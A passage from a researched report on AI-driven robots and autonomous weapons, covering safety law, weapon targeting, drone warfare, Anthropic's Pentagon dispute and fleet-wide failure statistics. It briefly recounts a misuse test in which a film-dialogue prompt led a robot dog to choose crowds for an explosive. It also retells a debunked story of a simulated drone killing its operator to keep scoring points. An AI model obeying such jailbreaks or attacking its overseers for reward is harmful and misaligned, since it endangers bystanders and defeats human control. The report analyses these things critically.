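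Sitting down takes time, so the robot has to start early. If it takes one second, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.6 metres before the robot has finished. Agility also uses what it calls "proprietary AI algorithms" to watch for people, so this protection still depends partly on software detecting them correctly, which makes it less independent than a light curtain. But detecting a person is a much narrower task than planning a day's work, and engineers can measure how often the detector fails.

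### The law in Europe

Franklin stresses that standards are not law, although customers and regulators often require companies to follow them. In the European Union, two laws set the binding rules for most robots, and both are changing.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends both laws, entered into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 |
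| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk uses that affect fundamental rights |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys, and equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines, including those with autonomous functions, before anyone sells or uses them in the EU. It applies from 20 January 2027. Some documents give 14 January, which the EU later corrected, according to a table by the consultancy IBF Solutions. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers must use the old directive through 19 January and the new regulation from the next day.

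The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on high-risk systems, including AI that acts as a safety component in a product. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation originally both covered machinery, which could have meant two assessments of the same robot. The EU's omnibus law removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Caroli (2026), in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act*, reports that the European Parliament had wanted to exempt every regulated product, but the final text moved only machinery.

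Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, which presents the European Trade Union Confederation's case, calls the result a two-year limbo. It gives the hypothetical example of a forklift whose automatic braking fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The confederation worries that nobody knows how fully the Commission will carry over the AI Act's protections. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) instead presents the aim as reorganising the duties, not removing them, and says the regulation's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime.

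The unions are right about the uncertainty, but moving machinery out of the AI Act didn't cause most of the delay. The rules for medical devices and toys, which stayed under the Act, are also delayed until August 2028. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation has special assessment procedures for machine-learning systems that perform safety functions. Manufacturers asked in a *Joint industry position* to postpone these procedures by at least 24 months, but the omnibus law's changes to the regulation did not do so.

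The definition of a safety function may leave a bigger gap. A person-detector that triggers the brakes clearly qualifies, but a planner that decides which bottle to fetch may not if the manufacturer relies on a separate layer to keep people safe.

### China, the United States and the United Kingdom

China has moved faster than anyone else to set standards for humanoid robots. Its first six national standards take effect on 1 April 2027 and cover general rules, perception, planning, movement, handling objects and simulated testing. Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) describes a recommended top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. Under the assumptions used above, a robot at that speed would still need 0.69 metres of separation from people.

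The speed is only a recommendation, although the newspaper calls it a safety red line. The perception standard is also a recommended one, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Many of the requirements concern capability, such as succeeding in at least 90% of attempts to grasp a rigid object.

Binding rules will take longer. In December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, with 18 months to develop each, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026). They are therefore unlikely to be ready before mid-2028. One, on ethics, would forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence and require each robot to have a tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*.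 The identifier could help investigators after an accident.

The United States has no comparable national rules for humanoids, and its workplace-safety agency relies mainly on employers' general duties. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal regulator, NHTSA, can require a recall afterwards. States decide whether driverless cars may operate, and California has used that power against Cruise and Waymo.

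The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles under which self-driving cars must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025 the government said it aimed to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027. The UK has no equivalent law for humanoid robots, which come under general machinery and product-safety law. Northern Ireland also follows EU machinery law under its post-Brexit arrangements.

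All these systems need a rule for who pays when a robot injures someone. Barez asks whether it should be the user who gave the command, the company that built the robot's body or the company that trained its model, and notes that courts have not yet tested existing liability laws on such robots. For driverless cars, British law makes the insurer compensate the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A 2022 regulation in Shenzhen, China, makes the owner or manager pay when a driverless car is at fault, though they may have a claim against the manufacturer for a defect.

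The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Barez's description of the law as completely unprepared is therefore too strong for Europe. But a victim may still struggle to show that a planner was defective if it made a reasonable choice from bad information.

### Harmful plans made of permitted movements

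Limits on distance, speed and force apply regardless of why a robot moves. A speed cap of 0.5 m/s works equally well whether the robot's planner misinterpreted its instructions, was trained on a faulty reward or is controlled by an attacker.

But such limits don't prevent harm caused by movements that stay within them. A robot can switch off a patient's oxygen supply with a light touch, at walking pace, without going near anyone. In a misuse test by Barez and his colleagues, a prompt written as film dialogue got a commercial robot dog to pick out crowds as places to put an explosive device. Walking up to a crowd and stopping would not break the limits on speed or force.

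Checking a robot's whole plan is much harder than checking its individual movements. A robot with 20 skills can combine them into about 10 trillion different ten-step sequences, and whether a sequence is harmful depends on details such as what is in a bottle or who is in the room. Feng and colleagues therefore want physical checks to work alongside checks on meaning and context. But checking meaning and context requires a model that understands the situation, which brings back the dependence on AI that the physical checks were supposed to remove.

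Stopping can also be the wrong response. A robot that freezes while holding a patient halfway out of bed has stayed within its limit but left the patient in danger. Designers need a safe fallback for each such task, and choosing between fallbacks again requires the robot to assess the situation correctly, which the Cruise taxi failed to do when it pulled over.

People can block some harmful plans by changing the robot's surroundings. A hospital could keep its medicines in a cabinet that opens only with a nurse's badge, so that a robot can't take any by itself, whatever its plan. But the cabinet can't stop the robot from picking up the wrong bottle after a nurse has opened it.

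## Weapons that select and attack targets on their own

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Limits on speed and force, which can protect patients from a hospital robot, can't make a weapon safe, because a weapon has to do damage to be useful. Whether an autonomous weapon harms the wrong people depends on the choices its users make before activating it and on how well its software recognises targets.

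Some of these weapons are decades old and quite simple. Israel's Harpy drone circles an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Autonomous weapons don't have to use AI, as the Turkish news channel Anews points out. Many military drones aren't autonomous weapons, because a person steers them and decides when to attack.

### From activation to strike

A commander first decides to use the weapon. An operator then sets the limits of its search, typically an area, a period of time and a target profile. The profile describes what to attack by features the sensors can measure, such as the frequency of a radar or the shape and heat of a tank.

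Once the operator activates the weapon, software steers it to the area and compares each object it detects with the profile. If the match passes a threshold, the software selects the object and the weapon attacks. Some designs give a person a few seconds to call off the attack by radio. Others have no radio link, or lose it when the enemy jams the signal.

People therefore choose the type of target and roughly where and when to attack, but not the individual target. The operator may not know exactly what the weapon will hit.

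The threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose the area contains 5 tanks and 200 civilian vehicles, and engineers can choose between two settings. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Threshold | Tanks recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for tanks | Expected selections | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 2% | 4.75 tanks, 4 civilian vehicles | 46% |
| High | 70% | 0.2% | 3.5 tanks, 0.4 civilian vehicles | 10% |

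The surroundings matter as much as the software. If four of the tanks drive away before the weapon arrives, the operator's information is out of date. The same weapon, set to the high threshold, is then expected to select 0.7 tanks and 0.4 civilian vehicles, so 36% of its selections are wrong.

### Who picks the target

News reports about "AI drones" often fail to distinguish between three arrangements that give people very different roles.

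| Arrangement | Who picks the target | What the software does | If the radio link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | A pilot watching live video | Keeps the drone stable | The drone usually misses |
| Terminal guidance | A pilot who marks the target on a screen | Steers to the marked target in the last seconds | The attack continues |
| Machine selection | The software, within limits a person set | Searches, selects and attacks | The search and the attack continue |

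American policy treats a weapon with terminal guidance as semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. Such a weapon can still hit something nobody chose, for example if smoke hides the intended tank and the software starts tracking a parked van instead.

Going from terminal guidance to autonomous target selection can require only a small change. Software that draws boxes around likely vehicles to help a pilot can already find possible targets, which is much of what choosing one requires. An engineer could remove the need for the pilot's click with a software update, and the drone would look the same from the outside.

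This makes it hard to agree on terms. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the lack of an agreed meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans. Governments also choose definitions that suit them. In 2022, China proposed treating autonomous weapons as unacceptable if they had five features, including being impossible to stop after activation, which few armies would want.

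### Divergence when harm is intended

A weapon that kills an enemy soldier is doing what its users want, although it acts against the soldier's most basic interests. For weapons, divergence therefore has to mean departing from what the people who launched the weapon intended. If the weapon kills civilians because they intended it to, that is misuse rather than divergence.

A weapon can strike the wrong target, such as an ambulance shaped like an army lorry. It can also strike a legitimate target at the wrong time, such as after the crew has surrendered or while a school bus is overtaking it. Finally, it can cause an escalation that nobody chose, for example by firing on another country's patrol, whose own weapons automatically fire back.

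### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented errors happened during the invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. On 23 March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border destroyed a British Tornado. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to respond, lacked a full communications link to their headquarters and had trained to trust the system. The signal identifying the Tornado as friendly was probably not working.

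On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who led the group that drafted US policy on autonomous weapons, the software had falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile. A commander ordered the launchers made ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired without anyone approving the launch.

A person approved the launch against the Tornado, but the outcome was the same. The operators had little information beyond the software's classification and no time to look for more.

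A small unwanted escalation also occurred between the two shootdowns, when the warning equipment in an American F-16 indicated that a radar had locked on to it. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt.

Coalition aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which helps to explain these mistakes. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine ballistic missile attacks during the campaign and about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. If the software had recognised every missile and misclassified only one flight in 10,000, it would still have produced about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong.

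### The disputed Libya report

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described attacks on retreating troops a year earlier. The panel mentioned uncrewed aircraft and autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish drone, and wrote that the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. Many news outlets presented this as the first time a drone had killed people by its own decision.

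The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in Libya or that one had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, said that an operator has to approve each attack. The report is evidence that someone sent a drone with an autonomous mode into a war, but not that anyone used the mode.

### The simulated drone that killed its operator

Another widely repeated story is false. In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his account, the drone killed its human operator because the operator sometimes forbade an attack. After training taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communications tower instead.

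Hamilton later said that he had misspoken and that the story was a "thought experiment". The Air Force had never run such a simulation.

The reasoning in the story is still sound, because it describes a misspecified objective, a known problem, but the story is not evidence from a test. If each site is worth 10 points and the operator forbids 3 attacks out of 10, a drone that obeys scores 70 and one that can't receive the order scores 100. Training could lead a drone to attack its operator for the higher score only if the simulator included an operator it could attack.

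### What is known about Ukraine

Since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, both sides have used drones in enormous numbers. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that drones account for about 70% of Russian casualties. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, claims that drones carry out more than 95% of strikes (*Former Defence Minister Fedorov announced launch of "Army of Robots"*). The figures measure different things, and neither shows how many drones chose their own targets.

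Ground robots have spread quickly in the war in Ukraine without much autonomy. Military Times' *Ukraine’s former defense minister launches ‘Manhattan Project’ for killer robots* (2026) reports that a human operator almost always controls them, usually over the satellite network Starlink. Ukrainian troops used them for more than 25,000 supply and evacuation missions in August 2026, 3.3 times as many as in January.

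Terminal guidance has become common in aerial drones. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10 to 20% to about 70 to 80%. She described these drones as partly autonomous, with people still choosing the targets.

In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with drones it had smuggled across the border in lorries. Its security service said that operators flew the drones, but that some lost their signal and used AI to continue along planned routes. People had picked the target aircraft in advance.

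The strongest public claim that a weapon selects its own targets concerns the V2U, a Russian drone. Ukraine's military intelligence said in June 2025 that the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. This may well be true, since the necessary computers are cheap and widely available, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy. Examining a captured drone can show what its software is able to do, but not whether a person or the software chose the target in a particular attack.

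Anews likewise says of military systems in general that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in an attack. There is good evidence that drones in Ukraine steer themselves to targets people have chosen, but much weaker evidence that they have killed people selected only by software. Some drones may have done so without anyone outside the two armies being able to tell.

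### Programmes and money

The largest known funding request is from the United States, where the Trump administration asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) for fiscal year 2027. The group develops and buys uncrewed systems, and the request is about 243 times the $225 million it received for 2026. *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish news report from Verkkouutiset, compares the 2027 request with the $57.2 billion requested for the entire Marine Corps.

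The request is not approved spending. The Pentagon wanted $350 billion of its budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a spending bill by simple majority. Defense Daily's *Pentagon May Make ‘Tradeoffs’ For Low-Cost Autonomous Tech Without Reconciliation Funds* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, as saying that without this money "we just won't be able to buy as much or move as fast".

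The money isn't all for autonomous weapons either. The budget documents gave no details of how DAWG would spend it. Verkkouutiset reports that, according to a senator, the group would lead work on larger attack drones and small uncrewed boats, while a separate programme handled small drones. Some of these machines might select targets on their own, but others might need a person to approve every shot.

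On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, it is meant to get all the armed forces to adopt autonomous and robotic systems faster. A Senate committee had already included a robot warfare command in its draft defence bill in June (Novelly, 2026, *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*).

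The Autonomous Warfare Command may not open on time. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November and reported on it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The target date for the command to begin limited operations is 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs legislation, although according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. The start-up money is supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, but Myers (2026) reported in October, in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, that the bill's passage was in doubt.

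Ukraine has ambitious plans on a much smaller budget. Fedorov, the defence minister whom President Zelenskyy dismissed in July 2026, launched a private initiative called the Army of Robots in September. The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* reports that he wants a humanoid robot to kill an enemy soldier within six months, and robots to take an enemy position without infantry within twelve. Today, soldiers still have to follow an all-robot assault to occupy the ground.

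Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine’s former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* that Fedorov hopes to pay about $10,000 per robot and thinks Ukraine needs tens of thousands. At that price, 20,000 robots would cost $200 million, less than 0.4% of the request for DAWG. The price is only a target, and the video he used to present the plan was AI-generated. His schedule looks very optimistic because humanoids still handle objects badly.

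Russia announced in November 2025 that it had formed a separate branch for uncrewed systems, as Ukraine had done the year before. At a military parade in Beijing in September 2025, China showed uncrewed combat aircraft, large uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots. Observers can't tell from a parade which decisions the software makes, and neither Russia nor China publishes a budget for autonomous weapons that can be compared with the American one.

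### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a disagreement about whether AI is reliable enough for such weapons ended up in court. Anthropic's model Claude was already running on the US government's classified networks, where agencies used it for intelligence analysis and operational planning. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained on 26 February why he would not permit two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

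Amodei called partly autonomous weapons like those in Ukraine vital, and wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical too. But he objected that today's leading AI models are "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and that the necessary oversight doesn't exist. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

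Amodei said the Pentagon would sign contracts only with AI companies that agreed to "any lawful use". It threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to remove its safeguards. Amodei considered these threats contradictory, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential.

The label came in a letter on 4 March. The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that the label applied only to customers' use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He announced a legal challenge and offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost while the Pentagon switched to another provider.

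Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation 2–1 on 25 September. The majority took seriously Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The dissenting judge wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as such a risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation under another law, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety.

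These rulings are about the government's power to exclude a supplier, so they don't settle whether Amodei is right about reliability. Claude's misjudgements in the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July support his view of general-purpose models. They are less relevant to a missile that only has to recognise warships, because engineers can test such a narrow system much more thoroughly.

### American policy

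American policy allows autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires them to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and why to use the weapon, so no one has to approve each attack.

Under the 2023 version, senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Testers must check that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If a weapon can't keep an attack within the intended time and area, it must end the attack or prompt the operator for input.

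The directive may be changing. In May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst told a hearing that the military was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions faster than was expected when the directive was written. Michael replied that it "absolutely needs updating" (Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026)). On 5 June, President Trump gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update (White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026)). Vincent's December article on the new command doesn't mention a revised directive, so it is unclear whether the 2023 rules still apply.

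The same memorandum affects companies in Anthropic's position. It orders agencies to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

Military planners are already preparing for less human involvement. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. In the doctrine, planners expect a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and say the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that its AI does not autonomously select or strike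 targets, and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two accounts can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and these parts of the doctrine are about the future.

### The Geneva talks

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the existing laws of war apply to them. These laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. For more than a decade, governments have discussed whether to add rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

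The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Its 128 member states agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not agree to make it binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). A group of government experts will develop the text in 2027 and 2028, then recommend its legal form. It could become a binding protocol or a set of voluntary guidelines.

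Nearly 100 countries wanted a binding treaty soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed any such commitment, and the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. Russian objections over procedure also forced the cancellation of several meetings earlier in the week.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement", although the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and urged governments to act on a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee in October (Anews). The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters could start negotiations there, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might refuse to join.

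### The case for autonomy

Jamming is the most practical argument for autonomy. A remotely controlled drone is useless once the enemy blocks its signal, but one that can finish the attack by itself still works. This is a strong argument for terminal guidance but a weaker one for letting software select the target, because a pilot can often mark the target before the signal fails, and some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable that radio jamming can't affect. The software has to choose only when the link fails before anyone has seen the target. Jamming also prevents the operator from calling off a mistaken attack, so nobody can correct the software in the situation where autonomy is most useful.

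Speed matters most in defence. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes Michael on a planned space-based interceptor, which would have to hit a Chinese hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch, before the missile releases decoys. A person could hardly assess the situation and approve the shot in that time. The argument is convincing here because a false alarm may do less harm than a missed missile, and the target contains no people. But the Patriot, also a missile defence system, killed three people in aircraft.

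Speed is a much weaker argument for autonomy in a drone that hunts soldiers, because waiting ten seconds for human approval usually risks only a missed opportunity. Speed also makes escalation harder to stop. Two opposing systems that each return fire within a second could exchange 30 volleys in a minute, before either government knew that fighting had begun. No known war has started this way, so the danger remains conjecture.

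Supporters also argue that autonomous weapons can be more precise than people, who get tired and frightened. Bondar's figures suggest that software is much better at hitting a chosen vehicle than a pilot whose signal is failing. Missing less often should reduce the number of bystanders hurt. Some targeting experts hope software could compare a proposed target with public maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

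However, hitting a target accurately is a different skill from choosing the right one. A guided drone that hits 80% of the vehicles it aims at will also hit 80% of the ambulances it mistakes for army lorries. Using software to warn a person about a suspicious target is a reason to use AI in targeting, but not a reason to remove the person.

### The Red Cross's case

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a binding treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict. The treaty would restrict all other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting what they may target, where they may operate and for how long.

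Its main argument is that the law requires judgements about particular circumstances. A commander has to weigh the expected military advantage of an attack against the expected harm to civilians. A commander who doesn't know what the weapon will strike, or when, can't do this properly. The tank example shows why, since the share of wrong selections rose from 10% to 36% only because four tanks had left.

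Opponents of new rules reply that existing law already covers this. A commander who can't predict a weapon's effects well enough to protect civilians may not use it, and under American targeting doctrine, commanders remain responsible whatever automated tools they use. They are right about the law, but it leaves each military to judge how predictable a weapon must be, often based on secret tests. Specific limits on area and time would be easier to check.

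Another reason for the ban on targeting people is that their status can change in a moment, whereas a tank's appearance usually identifies it. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes a protected person, even if still in uniform with a rifle nearby. No public test has shown that a weapon can recognise surrender reliably in combat, and an enemy could pretend to surrender to exploit a weapon designed to recognise it. Defenders of autonomy could reply that people also shoot soldiers who are trying to surrender, and that weapons with better sensors might one day do better than people.

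The UN human rights office also warns that, without a ban, armed groups and criminal organisations may find it increasingly easy to get autonomous weapons that target people. Such groups would ignore a treaty, and they could build a crude version from civilian drones and freely available software. A treaty could still make the more capable versions harder to get by restricting the companies that make and export them.

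## Current production programmes and failures shared by many robots

Civilian robots carry no weapons, but companies are putting more of them among people every month. Their number matters because wide deployment is one of the argument's five premises, and because a large fleet can fail in ways that a single robot can't. Some published figures count robots that customers have received, while others count robots that a company hopes to build. Hardly any separate robots that work by themselves from those that a person steers.

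### Driverless taxis in service

Waymo's November 2026 recalls covered 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). A spring recall had covered 3,791 cars built up to 20 April (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*, 2026). The fleet therefore grew by about 100 cars a month.

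Driverless cars provided 1,528,823 rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day, according to the state regulator's figure cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

The largest Chinese service is probably Baidu's Apollo Go. It was present in 28 cities and had completed more than 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) of fully driverless travel, according to FintecDaily's (2026) summary of Baidu's results for the second quarter of 2026. That distance is a little over half of Waymo's total. More than 1,000 of its cars operated in Wuhan alone, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*.

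### Humanoids delivered, by maker

Chinese companies dominate humanoid shipments in every market research firm's estimate. The 2025 figures in the table are from Omdia, as reported in TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026) and Eurasia Magazine's *Chinese firms lead global humanoid robot production in 2025* (2026). The figures for the first half of 2026 are from Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). The last column applies the market shares in IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) to a total of 16,000 robots.

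| Maker | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 5,168 | about 9,700 | about 4,600 |
| Unitree | 4,200 | over 7,000 | about 4,200 |
| UBTECH | 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 3,200 |
| Galbot | no figure | over 1,100 | about 800 |
| Booster Robotics | no figure | no figure | about 850 |
| Tesla, Figure, Agility | 150 to 500 each | no figure | no figure |
| All makers | about 13,000 | over 22,000 | over 16,000 |

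The estimates differ a lot. Counterpoint counted around 16,000 humanoids installed in 2025, roughly 5% of them (800) made by Tesla (Gizmochina (2026)). For the first half of 2026, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 instead of 22,000, and attributed more than 97% of them to Chinese makers (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026)). If that share is right, Tesla, Figure, Agility and every other maker outside China shipped fewer than 600 combined in those six months.

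AgiBot says it had built 20,000 humanoids by September (Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026)), close to the total of about 19,500 from the estimates in its column. This is only weak confirmation of the estimates, because research firms often get their numbers from the manufacturers.

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in operation in 2024, more than 80 times the number of humanoids shipped since the start of 2025. Most of these industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor. Delivery robots are much rarer than industrial robots. Serve Robotics, one of the larger American operators of robots that carry food along pavements, had about 2,000 at the end of 2025.

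### Earlier targets and what companies built

Serve had promised 2,000 robots by that date, so it met its target. Better-known companies have often missed theirs by a wide margin.

In March 2018, Waymo and Jaguar announced that they would build up to 20,000 driverless electric cars in the first two years of production. In late November 2026, Waymo had 4,500 driverless cars. Stumpf reports that it now aims for 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. To reach the 2027 target, it would have to add nearly 1,200 cars a month, about 12 times its recent pace.

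Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2025 that the company's internal plan was to build about 10,000 Optimus humanoids that year, though he thought a total of several thousand was more likely. Omdia put Tesla's shipments at 500 at most. Shipment figures could miss robots that Tesla kept for its own use, but Counterpoint counted installed robots and found only about 800.

UBTECH raised its 2026 target for the Walker S, its factory humanoid, to 5,000 robots from 2,000–3,000. It had not reached that target after the first nine months, when it had shipped roughly 4,200 humanoids of all models. Part of its recent growth came from a new line of lifelike robots for reception desks and exhibitions.

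Forecasts for the whole industry have been more accurate this year. In August, Counterpoint predicted more than 50,000 shipments in 2026. Makers had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September. To reach 50,000, they need to ship about 12,000 more in the last quarter, fewer than they shipped in the third.

### How many humanoids work by themselves

Humanoid robots that have been shipped aren't necessarily autonomous. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment and performance, or to research and the production of training data. Robots in these groups often follow a script or have a human operator. For example, operators usually steer the robots that produce training data. In a photograph in Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026), a student remotely controls a Unitree G1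 to make it grasp an object at a robotics competition in Hangzhou in October.

About 19% of the robots went to service and guidance, such as greeting visitors, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. Manufacturing, warehouses and logistics together received about 4,000 robots. In December, a Counterpoint director said that factory and warehouse projects were still at the proof-of-concept stage (IT之家). Growth is fastest in theme parks, shops and other public places. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by year-end.

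Smart Analytics Global appears to contradict this, as it puts more than 70% of shipments in "industrial and commercial" uses. The two firms probably classify the same robots differently, since a dancing robot that a shopping centre hires could count as either commercial or entertainment.

No manufacturer publishes how many hours its humanoid robots work without a remote operator or a script. Probably only a small fraction of the roughly 50,000 humanoids shipped since the start of 2025 choose their own movements among the public. Driverless taxis are much better evidence of what widespread autonomy is like.

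### What scale adds

Suppose 100,000 robots each make 1,000 consequential decisions a day, and each decision has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing. The expected number of failures is

100,000 × 1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.1 per day,

or one every ten days. A single robot with the same reliability would fail about once in 2,700 years, so a developer who tested a few dozen robots would almost certainly never see the failure.

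Now suppose the robots fail only because of a shared software fault, which makes 1,000 of them fail together once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. The average is still 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 failures per day, but the failures happen all at once instead of one at a time.

| | Separate failures | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of a whole year without a failure | practically zero | 96% |
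| Chance of five or more failures on a given day | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Failures on the worst day | probably 3 in 27 years | 1,000 |

A failure that strikes many machines together because they share software, data or a supplier is a common-cause failure. A little of it goes a long way. If each of *N* robots has a probability *p* of failing on a given day, the average number of failures is *Np*, and the variance, which measures how much the number swings from day to day, is

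N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ].

Here ρ is the correlation between any two robots' failures, from 0 if the failures are independent to 1 if they always happen together. The average doesn't depend on ρ. In the example, *p* is one in a million. If the shared fault can affect any 1,000 of the 100,000 robots, ρ is only about 0.01, but this multiplies the variance by about 1,000.

The worst day matters because a city's hospitals can easily treat one injured person every ten days, but not 1,000 in an afternoon. A clean record is also much less reassuring when robots share their software. The company with the shared fault would have a 96% chance of seeing nothing wrong in a year of operating its entire fleet.

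### Fleets that have failed together

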